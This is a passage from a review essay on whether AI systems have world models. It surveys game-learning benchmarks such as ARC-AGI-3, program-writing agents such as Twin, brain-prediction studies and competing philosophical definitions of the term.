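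The last column of the table shows that people could quickly beat a level again once they had beaten it, while the reasoning models were slower, mainly because they often repeated their first winning route exactly. A model that had gone to a locked door, then to the key, then back to the door would make the same unnecessary first trip again, even when the shorter route appeared in its written reasoning. Some smaller models also kept to the old route when a moving character was no longer where it had been. A player who plans with a causal model should avoid both mistakes. However, this repetition was less common in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models, so it isn't a general weakness of reasoning models.

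For the brain comparison, the researchers showed each model the games that people had played, moment by moment, and recorded its activations before it wrote anything. They fitted a weighted sum of the activations to part of the brain data and tested it on the rest. In visual areas, the strongest models' predictions correlated with brain activity at about 0.07 to 0.10, compared with less than 0.015 for the best deep reinforcement learner. The gap was smaller in frontal, parietal, motor and striatal regions, but the reasoning models were still well ahead. Networks of the same design with random weights did six to seven times worse than the trained ones.

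A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only one per cent of the variation. But brain scans are noisy, and the researchers could not easily estimate the highest score any model could get.

These results suggest that the networks represent the current state of a game somewhat as brains do, which is closer to the weak sense of "world model" than to the strong one. They provide little evidence about learning. The predictions were almost as good when a model was given only the last tenth of a game's history, although a player who had worked out the rules would have used the whole history to do so. The model that best predicted brain activity, a mid-sized Qwen, was also not the one that played most like people. The comparison with EMPA used only a compressed version of the rules it inferred, not its exploration or planning. Botos and colleagues also describe the match as one of representations, not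 of learning or planning.

### From phone games to ARC-AGI-3

VGDL games are old and simple. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried to build the steady supply of new games that the earlier proposal called for. They had a language model write simplified versions of popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam. People then played these versions and asked for corrections. Each game took about half an hour to make.

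In February 2026 they reported results for 100 games. They gave 106 people two minutes on each of ten games, and tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The best model scored 8.5 per cent of the human median. That figure is a geometric mean, so very low scores on some games reduce it sharply. A model that equalled the median person on half the games and scored 1 per cent on the rest would get only 10 per cent. Still, the models were poor at most of the games. They made almost no progress on 30 to 40 per cent of them, and did worst on games that require memory, planning or learning how the game works. Slow reactions can't explain much of this, because the game paused while a model was thinking and the gap was about as large in puzzles and turn-based games.

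Those models are now several generations old. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested somewhat later models on Earthborne Rangers, a long board game with 21 objectives, and found a similar weakness. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly improved with practice, and a detailed strategy guide helped them reach only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. An expert reached 20. Since the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI has seen frontier models score above the median person on average, but this doesn't show that they now improve with practice, which was the original question.

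ARC-AGI-3 shows the fastest change. It is a set of 135 games by the ARC Prize Foundation, whose co-founder François Chollet also co-wrote the novel-games proposal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys, a click or both. There are no instructions. Each completed level earns

level score = (actions a first-time human player took / actions the machine took)²

with a cap a little above 1. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count for nothing. The score therefore measures efficient learning, and a score of 30 per cent doesn't mean that a machine finished 30 per cent of the games.

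When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1 per cent. Some weeks later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18 per cent on games that the foundation keeps mostly private, according to notes by the blogger ddxgz. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) cites an analysis of how frontier models failed. A model could see correctly what one move did but infer the wrong general rule. It could also mistake the game for a different one, or finish a level without learning anything that helped with the next.

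In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on the same mostly private games. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 per cent on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, a result that ARC Prize verified.

The setup matters because it determines what a model can do between moves. In its adapted setup, the earlier GPT-6 Astra could write and run code, which the standard setup doesn't allow. On the 25 public games, it scored 68.3 with the standard setup and 100 with the adapted one.

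### Writing the rules down as code

Several groups have let a language model run code and had it write a program that behaves like the game. EMPA also had a program for each game, but it could only choose descriptions written in a language made for such games. The newer agents write in Python, which can express almost any rule.

*Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) starts each game with a program that predicts that nothing ever changes. In a game where the player clicks on tiles, the first click that changes a tile's colour proves the program wrong, and the language model has to rewrite it. Twin can't make another move until the program correctly reproduces every move so far. It then uses the program to search for a route to a win and follows that route one action at a time, stopping as soon as the real game differs from the prediction.

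Twin can't learn from the program what counts as winning, because no one has won yet. So it looks for reachable states that seem special, guesses that one of them is the goal, and goes there. In the tile game, it guessed that each outer tile should have the colour indicated by a symbol in the middle, and the level ended when it reached that state. When a guess is wrong, Twin rules that state out and tries another. Its first guess was right on 156 of the 179 levels it cleared.

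Twin's base model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 when it played directly and 93.3 with Twin. The same model scored 61.1 in Codex, OpenAI's standard coding agent, without Twin's procedures, so much of the improvement came from ordinary coding tools. The fairest estimate is that Twin's disciplined model-building added about 32 points.

Skoutnev and colleagues also checked whether the finished programs had just memorised the moves. They went back to states Twin had visited and tried actions it had never taken there. The programs correctly predicted all 4,096 cells of the next screen 70 per cent of the time, though this varied from 10 per cent in one game to 99 per cent in another. Twin's programs had learned general rules, but these were often incomplete.

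The method can also hinder progress. In one game with a hidden countdown, Twin spent 647 of its 701 actions on a single level testing ideas about the countdown, while plain Codex got further by trial and error.

*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds a step in which the agent looks for what its rules have in common. In a game where buttons move coloured tiles, the agent first wrote eleven rules about four types of button, then replaced them all with the single rule that every button only rearranges the tiles. Pressing buttons therefore never changes the number of tiles of each colour. If somebody repaints the only yellow tile, a level that needs a yellow tile becomes impossible, and the agent can prove this in the proof-checking language Lean without trying any moves.

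The agent's proofs are only as reliable as the rules it has learned. Pan and colleagues made two levels impossible by allowing slightly too few actions to win. The agent proved the levels impossible in all six of its runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, with coding tools, produced no proof in twelve runs. But in two of its six runs, the agent got the minimum number of actions needed to win wrong because it had learned an incorrect rule. When the researchers told it that the level could be won in fewer actions, it corrected its rules and proved the right minimum.

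They also tested two models on altered games. With new layouts of the coloured tiles, the rules predicted the result of all 4,160 moves. When the researchers changed what a click does in the other game, all 4,031 moves were inconsistent with the old rules. Detecting such a change is one of two things Ying and colleagues ask for; the other is revising the model afterwards.

| System | Base model | Score on the 25 public games |
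|---|---|---|
| Standard setup, no code | Claude Opus 5 | 40.7 |
| Codex without Twin | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.1 |
| Twin | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3 |
| Tycho, with automatic repair of the program | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.1 |
| Tycho, with a program only on request | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.5 |
| Tycho, with a program only on request | GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 | 100 |
| Algebraic World Model | Claude Opus 5 | 99.9 |

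Some of these scores don't come from a first encounter with a game. The Algebraic World Model's winning runs took 7,448 actions, against 17,135 for people, but in 22 of the games the agent had already played earlier sessions. Counting all its sessions, it took 24,604 actions, 44 per cent more than people. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes another system whose perfect scores came from replays, made after its developer had worked on the same public games. Ying and colleagues expected a fixed set of games to become less useful as a test in this way, and scores on the mostly private games are more informative as a result.

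### When a program helps

Lehmann and colleagues built Tycho to find out when an agent should use a program. They compared four policies using Claude Opus 4.8: reasoning without a program, writing one, asking a second agent to build one when needed, and having a second agent automatically repair one after every wrong prediction. Asking for a program when needed gave the highest score. Automatic repair produced programs that matched the observed moves much more accurately, but it scored about five points lower. An accurate program may still encode the wrong goal or describe details that don't affect the next decision. They ran each policy only once, so the exact gap is unreliable.

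Lehmann and colleagues later repeated the comparison with four newer models: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Sol and Astra. Every combination of model and policy averaged at least 98.68, including those with no program. The GPT-6.2 models still took fewer actions when they had a program. The Claude models didn't build programs unless prompted, but they also took fewer actions when repair was automatic. GPT-6.2 Sol got a perfect score for about $31, while Opus 5 had needed $2,986 less than four months earlier. The new models came out months after the public games, so their training data may have included some of those games, but their scores on the mostly private games suggest that this isn't the main reason they did so well.

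Writing programs also does not help much if the agent can't think of the right rule. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 games in which the whole world is usually one short line of text. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, the player must discover that standing on a particular symbol triples the length of a bridge. Many games have a sandbox for experiments, and careful experimenting carries no penalty as long as the player stays within the step limit.

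At least one person beat each of the 70 games at the first attempt, though these were mostly people who enjoy puzzles, and some played for over an hour. Claude Opus 5 beat 50 games and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18. When the researchers told Gemini the rules and aim of each game, without any advice on strategy, it beat 69. Evidently, Gemini could plan well enough with a model of the game but lacked the ability to work one out.

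In the three cases that allowed a comparison, coding agents did no better on the two hardest of the seven tiers than the same models without coding tools. One of these agents, Prime Agent with Opus 5, had scored 95.5 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. None of the agents had to write and check a program as Twin does, so the result doesn't test Twin's method. The runs ended in August 2026, before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

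Battleday and colleagues also translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people took. So some of the very low scores of spring 2026 probably came from trouble reading a large grid of colours, and may understate how well the models could learn rules.

### A network without written rules

A network can also learn a game's rules in its weights. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network called WARC on recordings of people playing some of the ARC-AGI-3 games, then gave it recordings of other games. WARC predicted each next screen and adjusted its weights after every move.

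Overall accuracy would have been a useless measure, because predicting that nothing changes is right for 98.8 per cent of cells. The researchers therefore identified 69 rules from the games' code and scored only the cells that each rule changed. WARC reached an average accuracy of 70 per cent on half of the rules after each had operated 36 times, and on 62 per cent of them after 100 times. The latter was more than twice as many as any other method they tried. WARC learned very few rules when its weights were frozen.

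WARC also predicted moves it had not seen, such as a familiar action in a new position, so it had learned more than a list of examples. It did worse on the next level, particularly with clicks. Learning from thirty-six examples is fast for a network of this kind but slow for a person, who might expect a tile that rotated one object to rotate the next.

### What this means for the strong view

Of all these machines' models, the programs that Twin and the Algebraic World Model write are the most like the models that the strong view attributes to people. The agents build these programs from reusable parts after limited interaction, and revise them when they fail. The goal can be changed by changing one function, much as a Frostbite player could take on a new goal if they stored the game's dynamics separately from its rewards. One can find out what would have happened after a different move by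 restarting the program from an earlier screen. The agents also avoid EMPA's main weakness, which was that people had to supply it with a language designed for the games.

These programs are not probabilistic, however. Twin keeps one program that makes definite predictions, while a Bayesian learner would keep several possibilities and a probability for each. A single program works in ARC-AGI-3 because the same action in the same state always has the same result. Skoutnev and colleagues say that a less predictable world would need a probabilistic version. Also, a language model suggests the rules, and the program serves to catch the bad ones. The programs' success doesn't explain how the language model produces a good rule, which is the part DiG-bench found hardest.

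The newest results are harder to reconcile with a strict version of the strong view. If Fable 5.2 can learn nearly all the public games without writing a program, then learning such games quickly doesn't require a separate, explicit causal model. Fable 5.2 may still have another kind of model. An agent that writes "the blue key opens the blue door" in its reasoning and then fetches the key is using causal knowledge, and its weights and activations may hold much more. Lake and colleagues had already allowed that a network might itself be the causal model, but the scores alone don't show whether Fable 5.2's network is one.

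The same authors doubted in 2016 that training on more data could give a network the head start that people bring to a new game. Language models now have such a head start, and it seems to come largely from text and code. This counts against their doubt but supports their view that fast learning requires prior knowledge. Double DQN had no such knowledge and needed thousands of times as much practice as people on half of EMPA's games.

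Where machines now match people's learning, they match it in the number of actions taken. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure the reasoning between actions. Twin processed about 224,000 tokens per action, and 2.6 billion over the 25 games. People playing for the first time can make only a few quick guesses about what each block might do.

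## Which systems should be said to have a world model?

Researchers say that a world model is present both in the Othello network and in Twin, an agent that can plan a route to a win and rewrite its rules after a wrong prediction. So someone who hears only that a system "has a world model" can't tell what it can do. People may define the term as they like, but a familiar name creates expectations. Quanta Magazine compared a world model to a "computational snow globe" that an AI system can use to try out decisions before acting on them. Readers who picture a snow globe will expect more of the Othello network than researchers have found in it. A good way to compare rival definitions is to ask what each would let people conclude about a system.

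### Reserving the name for rich models

Ying and colleagues think a static representation isn't enough, because people's world models help them adapt to new situations and are themselves highly adaptive. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (2025), the psychologist Gary Marcus instead defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable (and ideally up-to-date) internal representations" of a set of entities in some part of the world.

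Traditional chess programs meet this definition. Such a program records which piece is on which square and updates the record after every move, so it can determine whether a knight is blocking the queen. If it also stores earlier positions, it can detect when one has occurred three times, which makes the game a draw. ChatGPT correctly explained to Marcus that a queen can't jump over a knight, but it made that move in a game a reader sent him. People can trust a program that keeps a proper record of the board to make legal moves, even in positions nobody has seen before, so the term "world model" would be a useful guarantee if it were used only for systems like this.

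But the strict definitions conflict. Marcus counts a database of addresses and telephone numbers as a world model, although it contains no causes. He also says ants have one, because a wandering ant keeps track of its position and can go straight home. He objects that nobody can point to where a language model stores everything it knows about a particular person, but nobody can do that with a human brain either. If Tenenbaum is right that people build small models as needed and then discard them, much of what people know is not in a persistent model.

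Scott Alexander makes a related objection in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*. He thinks people have world models only in the way that they have utility functions, which are numerical rankings of everything they might want. In both cases, he says, people have messy patterns of thought that approximate the formal ideal when they work well. The conjunction errors people make about simple physical scenes support him, and a strict enough standard for having a world model would exclude human minds, which it was meant to describe.

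### Using it broadly

Li and colleagues want "world model" to cover both a person's causal model and much weaker representations, provided that an experiment can show whether a network has one. They mention a 2021 study that its co-author Jacob Andreas describes in his lecture *Language Models as World Models* (2024). In the study, a language model read instructions for pouring coloured liquids from one beaker to another. A linear probe then recovered the exact contents of about 75 per cent of the beakers from the model's activations, compared with the 63 per cent that can be got right by assuming that nothing ever changes.

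The probe can recover facts such as what is in the second beaker now. Its success doesn't show that the model could work out which beakers to mix to get a certain colour, and may not even show that the model keeps track of the liquids. Andreas reports later work in which simple shortcuts, such as recording whether anyone has emptied a beaker, almost matched the probe's accuracy.

Li and colleagues have a good reason to use the term "world model" broadly. If it applied only to complete causal models, researchers would need another term for what they have found in such networks, and would have more difficulty comparing those findings with the cells that track a rat's location. But when the term is used this broadly, calling something a world model implies little more than that a simple function can recover some facts about the world.

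### Grading models by the questions they answer

Andreas prefers to treat being a model as a matter of degree. On his scale of maps, mechanical orreries and simulators, a model ranks higher if it answers harder questions and its user does less work to get the answers.

| Model of the solar system | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Map | How much further from the Sun is Saturn than Mercury? | When is the next eclipse? |
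| Orrery | When is the next eclipse? | What if Earth and Mars swapped places? |
| Simulator of gravity | What if Earth and Mars swapped places? | Anything that depends on what its physics leaves out |

To study the swapped planets with an orrery, someone would have to take it apart, calculate the new orbits separately and rebuild it. A simulator calculates the new orbits itself, though it needs a computer and a precise description of the starting conditions.

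In August 2024 Andreas placed language models somewhere between maps and orreries, and higher when they had tools or space to write out their reasoning. One reason was that researchers can alter a model's activations so that it treats Sundar Pichai as the head of Apple, but its representation of Google doesn't change to match. Andreas compares this to cutting out one piece of a map and pasting it somewhere else, which leaves the rest of the map unchanged even if the result is impossible.

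A map also needs something to read it, and Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, asks what does this inside a brain or a machine. In the Othello network, the later layers seem to read the encoding of the board, since only deeper networks use it to choose moves.

Grades are more informative than a yes or no, but a single scale can mislead because a system can do well in one respect and badly in another. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, object that the name is used for three different things: a predictor of what comes next, a representation of the present, and a model of causes. For example, the network trained on orbits predicted them very well but was a poor guide to the forces.

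### Knowledge and understanding

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, similarly distinguish instrumental from worldly knowledge. A system has instrumental knowledge if it can answer a wide range of questions successfully. It has worldly knowledge of a fact only if it uses a model of the world to grasp that fact. They asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they changed "ball" to "sphere" and "box" to "cube", it answered wrongly eight times out of ten.

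Changing the words would hardly affect someone who imagined the objects. GPT-4 may instead have compared how plausible the phrases sounded, which works better for common phrases than for rare ones. One pair of questions put to a 2023 model is weak evidence about language models in general, but this is a good kind of test. Yildirim and Paul suspect that a language model acquires worldly knowledge only to the extent that its training makes the extra computation worthwhile. For example, a rough mental simulation is enough to predict whether a liquid will flow left or right, but predicting its exact path requires a finer one.

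Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reply that a map doesn't know the way home. In their view, only the people who make and use maps have knowledge, and language models are tools of the same kind. This argument is about who can know things. Even if it is right, a language model could still contain a model of the world without knowing anything, as a map does.

Goddu and colleagues' other argument, which matters more here, is that no amount of prediction can lead to the idea of making something happen. For example, someone who repeatedly sees lights on a wall turn green, yellow and red can predict the next colour without realising that there is a traffic light outside. The barometer case partly supports this argument, because observations alone couldn't show which way the causes ran. But a language model's training text includes many reports of people changing things and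 seeing what followed. Recent agents also act in games and learn from the results.

Even a correct world model may not be enough for understanding. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) uses three cases from philosophy to argue this. It defines a world model as a representation of objects, their states and the rules for how those states change.

They use the example of Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer, made of dominoes that spring back up after falling. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in a row and tips the first, which sets off chains that check for divisors. If the machine finds a divisor, a particular stretch of dominoes falls. A model that tracks every domino will correctly predict that this stretch stays up. The real reason is that 641 is prime, but the model's only explanation is that the neighbouring dominoes stayed up too.

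Their second case is a famously short proof by Don Zagier that certain prime numbers are the sum of two squares, as 13 is the sum of 4 and 9. Many mathematicians can check every step and still struggle to see why the proof works. Their last case is Niels Bohr's theory that electrons can occupy only certain orbits. Following Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi argue that nobody understands the theory without knowing the problem it was meant to solve, which was to explain why atoms emit light only at sharply defined frequencies.

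One could answer that "641 is prime" might itself be a state in the model. Gupta and Pruthi object that a theory can never be wrong if any state can be added to it. That objection is fair when states are added after the fact, but this one makes testable predictions. With 642 dominoes, someone whose model includes divisibility knows at once that the stretch will fall, because 642 is even, without following any chain of dominoes. The domino computer therefore counts against models limited to visible objects more than against the strong sense, which already requires explanation. The Bohr case is harder to answer this way, because a perfect causal model of how atoms behave could leave out why someone proposed a theory of them.

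### Judging a model by its use

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) describes a pragmatist alternative to these views, which all suggest that some models are simply better than others. Realists think that the world has one true structure and that good models should all converge on it. Pragmatists think a good model captures the differences that matter to its owner's goals. A hunting tiger needs to know where its prey is and how to catch it, but not the position of every particle. A bat's model and a bee's model overlap to the extent that their lives do, and neither is more correct than the other.

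This explains how Craik's tide predictor could count as a model. It also fits what is known about people. Yildirim and Paul describe research in which people planning a path through a maze seem to use a simplified picture that leaves out many of the walls.

But whether a model is useful depends on the purpose. The network trained on the shortest taxi routes was very useful on ordinary trips and nearly useless when detours were common, so a pragmatist can call it a good model for the first purpose and a bad one for the second. Calling it a good model of Manhattan without naming a purpose would have misled anyone planning to use it during roadworks.

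### Five cases

The table applies the strong view's six criteria to five systems. The video predictor is a network that generates the next frames of a video, sometimes in response to a user's controls. The language model "answering directly" may reason in words but doesn't write a program. No single language model has taken all the relevant tests, so the two language model columns combine evidence from several models.

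| Criterion | Othello network | Video predictor | Language model answering directly | Language model writing a program | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative and probabilistic | Partly met: gives probabilities for moves, but represents one definite board | Partly met: generates frames, but perhaps not their hidden causes | Partly met: can express uncertainty, but an older model overreacted to surprises | Partly met: true of the tug-of-war programs, but Twin's rules are definite | Partly met: can use base rates, but often neglects them |
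| Causal | Partly met: the board code affects its moves, but it isn't known to compare possible moves | Unknown: may have learned only what usually follows an action | Unknown: acts on causal rules in games, but perhaps without a consistent model | Met within the program: one can change a line or replay a run | Met in familiar domains, such as colliding balls |
| Compositional | Partly met: combines codes for squares and colours, but also uses rules of thumb | Unknown: realistic frames don't reveal reusable parts | Partly met: combines words and positions regularly, but imperfectly | Met: programs consist of reusable functions | Met: people can interpret new combinations of new words |
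| Serves new goals | Unmet: only predicts legal moves | Unmet alone: another system has to choose the actions | Partly met: accepts new goals in words, with uneven success | Met: one can replace the goal and keep the rules | Met in simple games |
| Learned from little data | Unmet: 20 million games | Unmet: needs a large collection of videos | Partly met: learns new games quickly after vast training | Partly met: needs few moves, but relies on the same vast training | Met: learns new games in minutes |
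| Has levels and can be revised | Unmet: no known knowledge that helps with other games | Unknown: little evidence that it revises its rules after a surprise | Partly met: can correct itself, but its weights stay fixed | Partly met: rewrites failed programs, but often keeps nothing for the next task | Met: revises beliefs and applies them to new games |

Some of these marks are debatable. People also bring years of experience to a new game, so anyone who ignores how a learner gained its prior experience could mark the newest language models as meeting the fifth criterion. A program that meets the causal criterion may still be wrong about the world, because the criterion concerns only the kinds of question the program can answer.

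The video predictor has the most unknowns, partly because good pictures are poor evidence of a world model. World Labs, which makes video generators, gives the example of a city that looks flawless in a drone shot but falls apart when someone tries to drive through it. Kori and Russo explain that a generator that responds to controls predicts the effects of interventions only if nothing missing from the model influences both the action and its result. Suppose a network learns from dashboard camera footage. Drivers brake when they see danger, so braking often comes just before a crash. If the network had no information about the danger, it might generate crashes more often when a user pressed the brake.

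Writing a world model as a program changes its marks most for causes and goals, because other people can then run the model and alter it. Tenenbaum describes a study in which a language model turned descriptions of red and yellow blocks on a table into code for a physics simulation. When people guessed which colour would fall if somebody bumped the table, the simulations predicted their guesses almost as well as an earlier model that worked from pictures. Programs can also be less definite than Twin's. *PoE-World* (2025) describes a system that watches less than a minute of a game, writes many small programs, and multiplies their probabilities to predict the next state. The programs also work on new levels.

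### Where the dispute is about more than words

Ying and colleagues would probably fill in the Othello column much as Li and colleagues would. If they still disagreed about whether to say "world model", they would disagree only about how to use the term.

The unknown entries have to be settled by testing rather than by a choice of definition. If a language model has a consistent causal model, rewording a question shouldn't reverse its answer, and editing one fact should also change the facts that depend on it. Researchers can check both.

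The name causes real trouble when someone establishes the weak sense and then claims the powers of the strong one. The argument goes like this:

1. A probe can read the state of the board from a network's activations.
2. So the network has a world model.
3. Systems with world models can plan, explain events and cope with changes.
4. So the network can do these things.

Step 2 is true in the weak sense of "world model" and step 3 is true in the strong sense. No single sense makes both true, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

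Some real arguments are almost this simple. Gupta and Pruthi quote the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who in 2023 called the Othello research "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models" and said that such models understand the world to some extent. Ng admitted that there is no agreed test of understanding, but he still inferred understanding from the fact that the game board could be read from the network. He also generalized from a small network trained on one game to language models as a whole.

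Yildirim and Paul give reasons to doubt the second of these moves. The Othello network was trained on an enormous number of examples from a tiny world in which every square had its own token. Ordinary text covers the world much less thoroughly and doesn't divide it up so neatly. Even for colours, which have a simple structure and are written about constantly, one study found a correlation of only about 0.2 between the distances separating colours in language models and in human perception. Larger models may do better, but researchers would have to test that.

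The opposite mistake is to conclude that a system represents nothing because it fails a strong test. Marcus infers from ChatGPT's illegal chess moves that language models never form proper models of anything. The moves do show that ChatGPT had no record of the board that it could rely on, but it might have had an inaccurate record, or one that it didn't always use. Marcus wrote in 2025 that Othello was the only solid case he had seen of a generative system reliably maintaining a full model, but Gupta and Pruthi cite 2024 research that found similar evidence in language models trained on chess.

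Researchers can avoid both mistakes by describing what they found before they name it. For example, they can write that the network encodes the board and that editing that encoding changes its moves. Unlike "the network has a world model", this description does not suggest that the network can plan.
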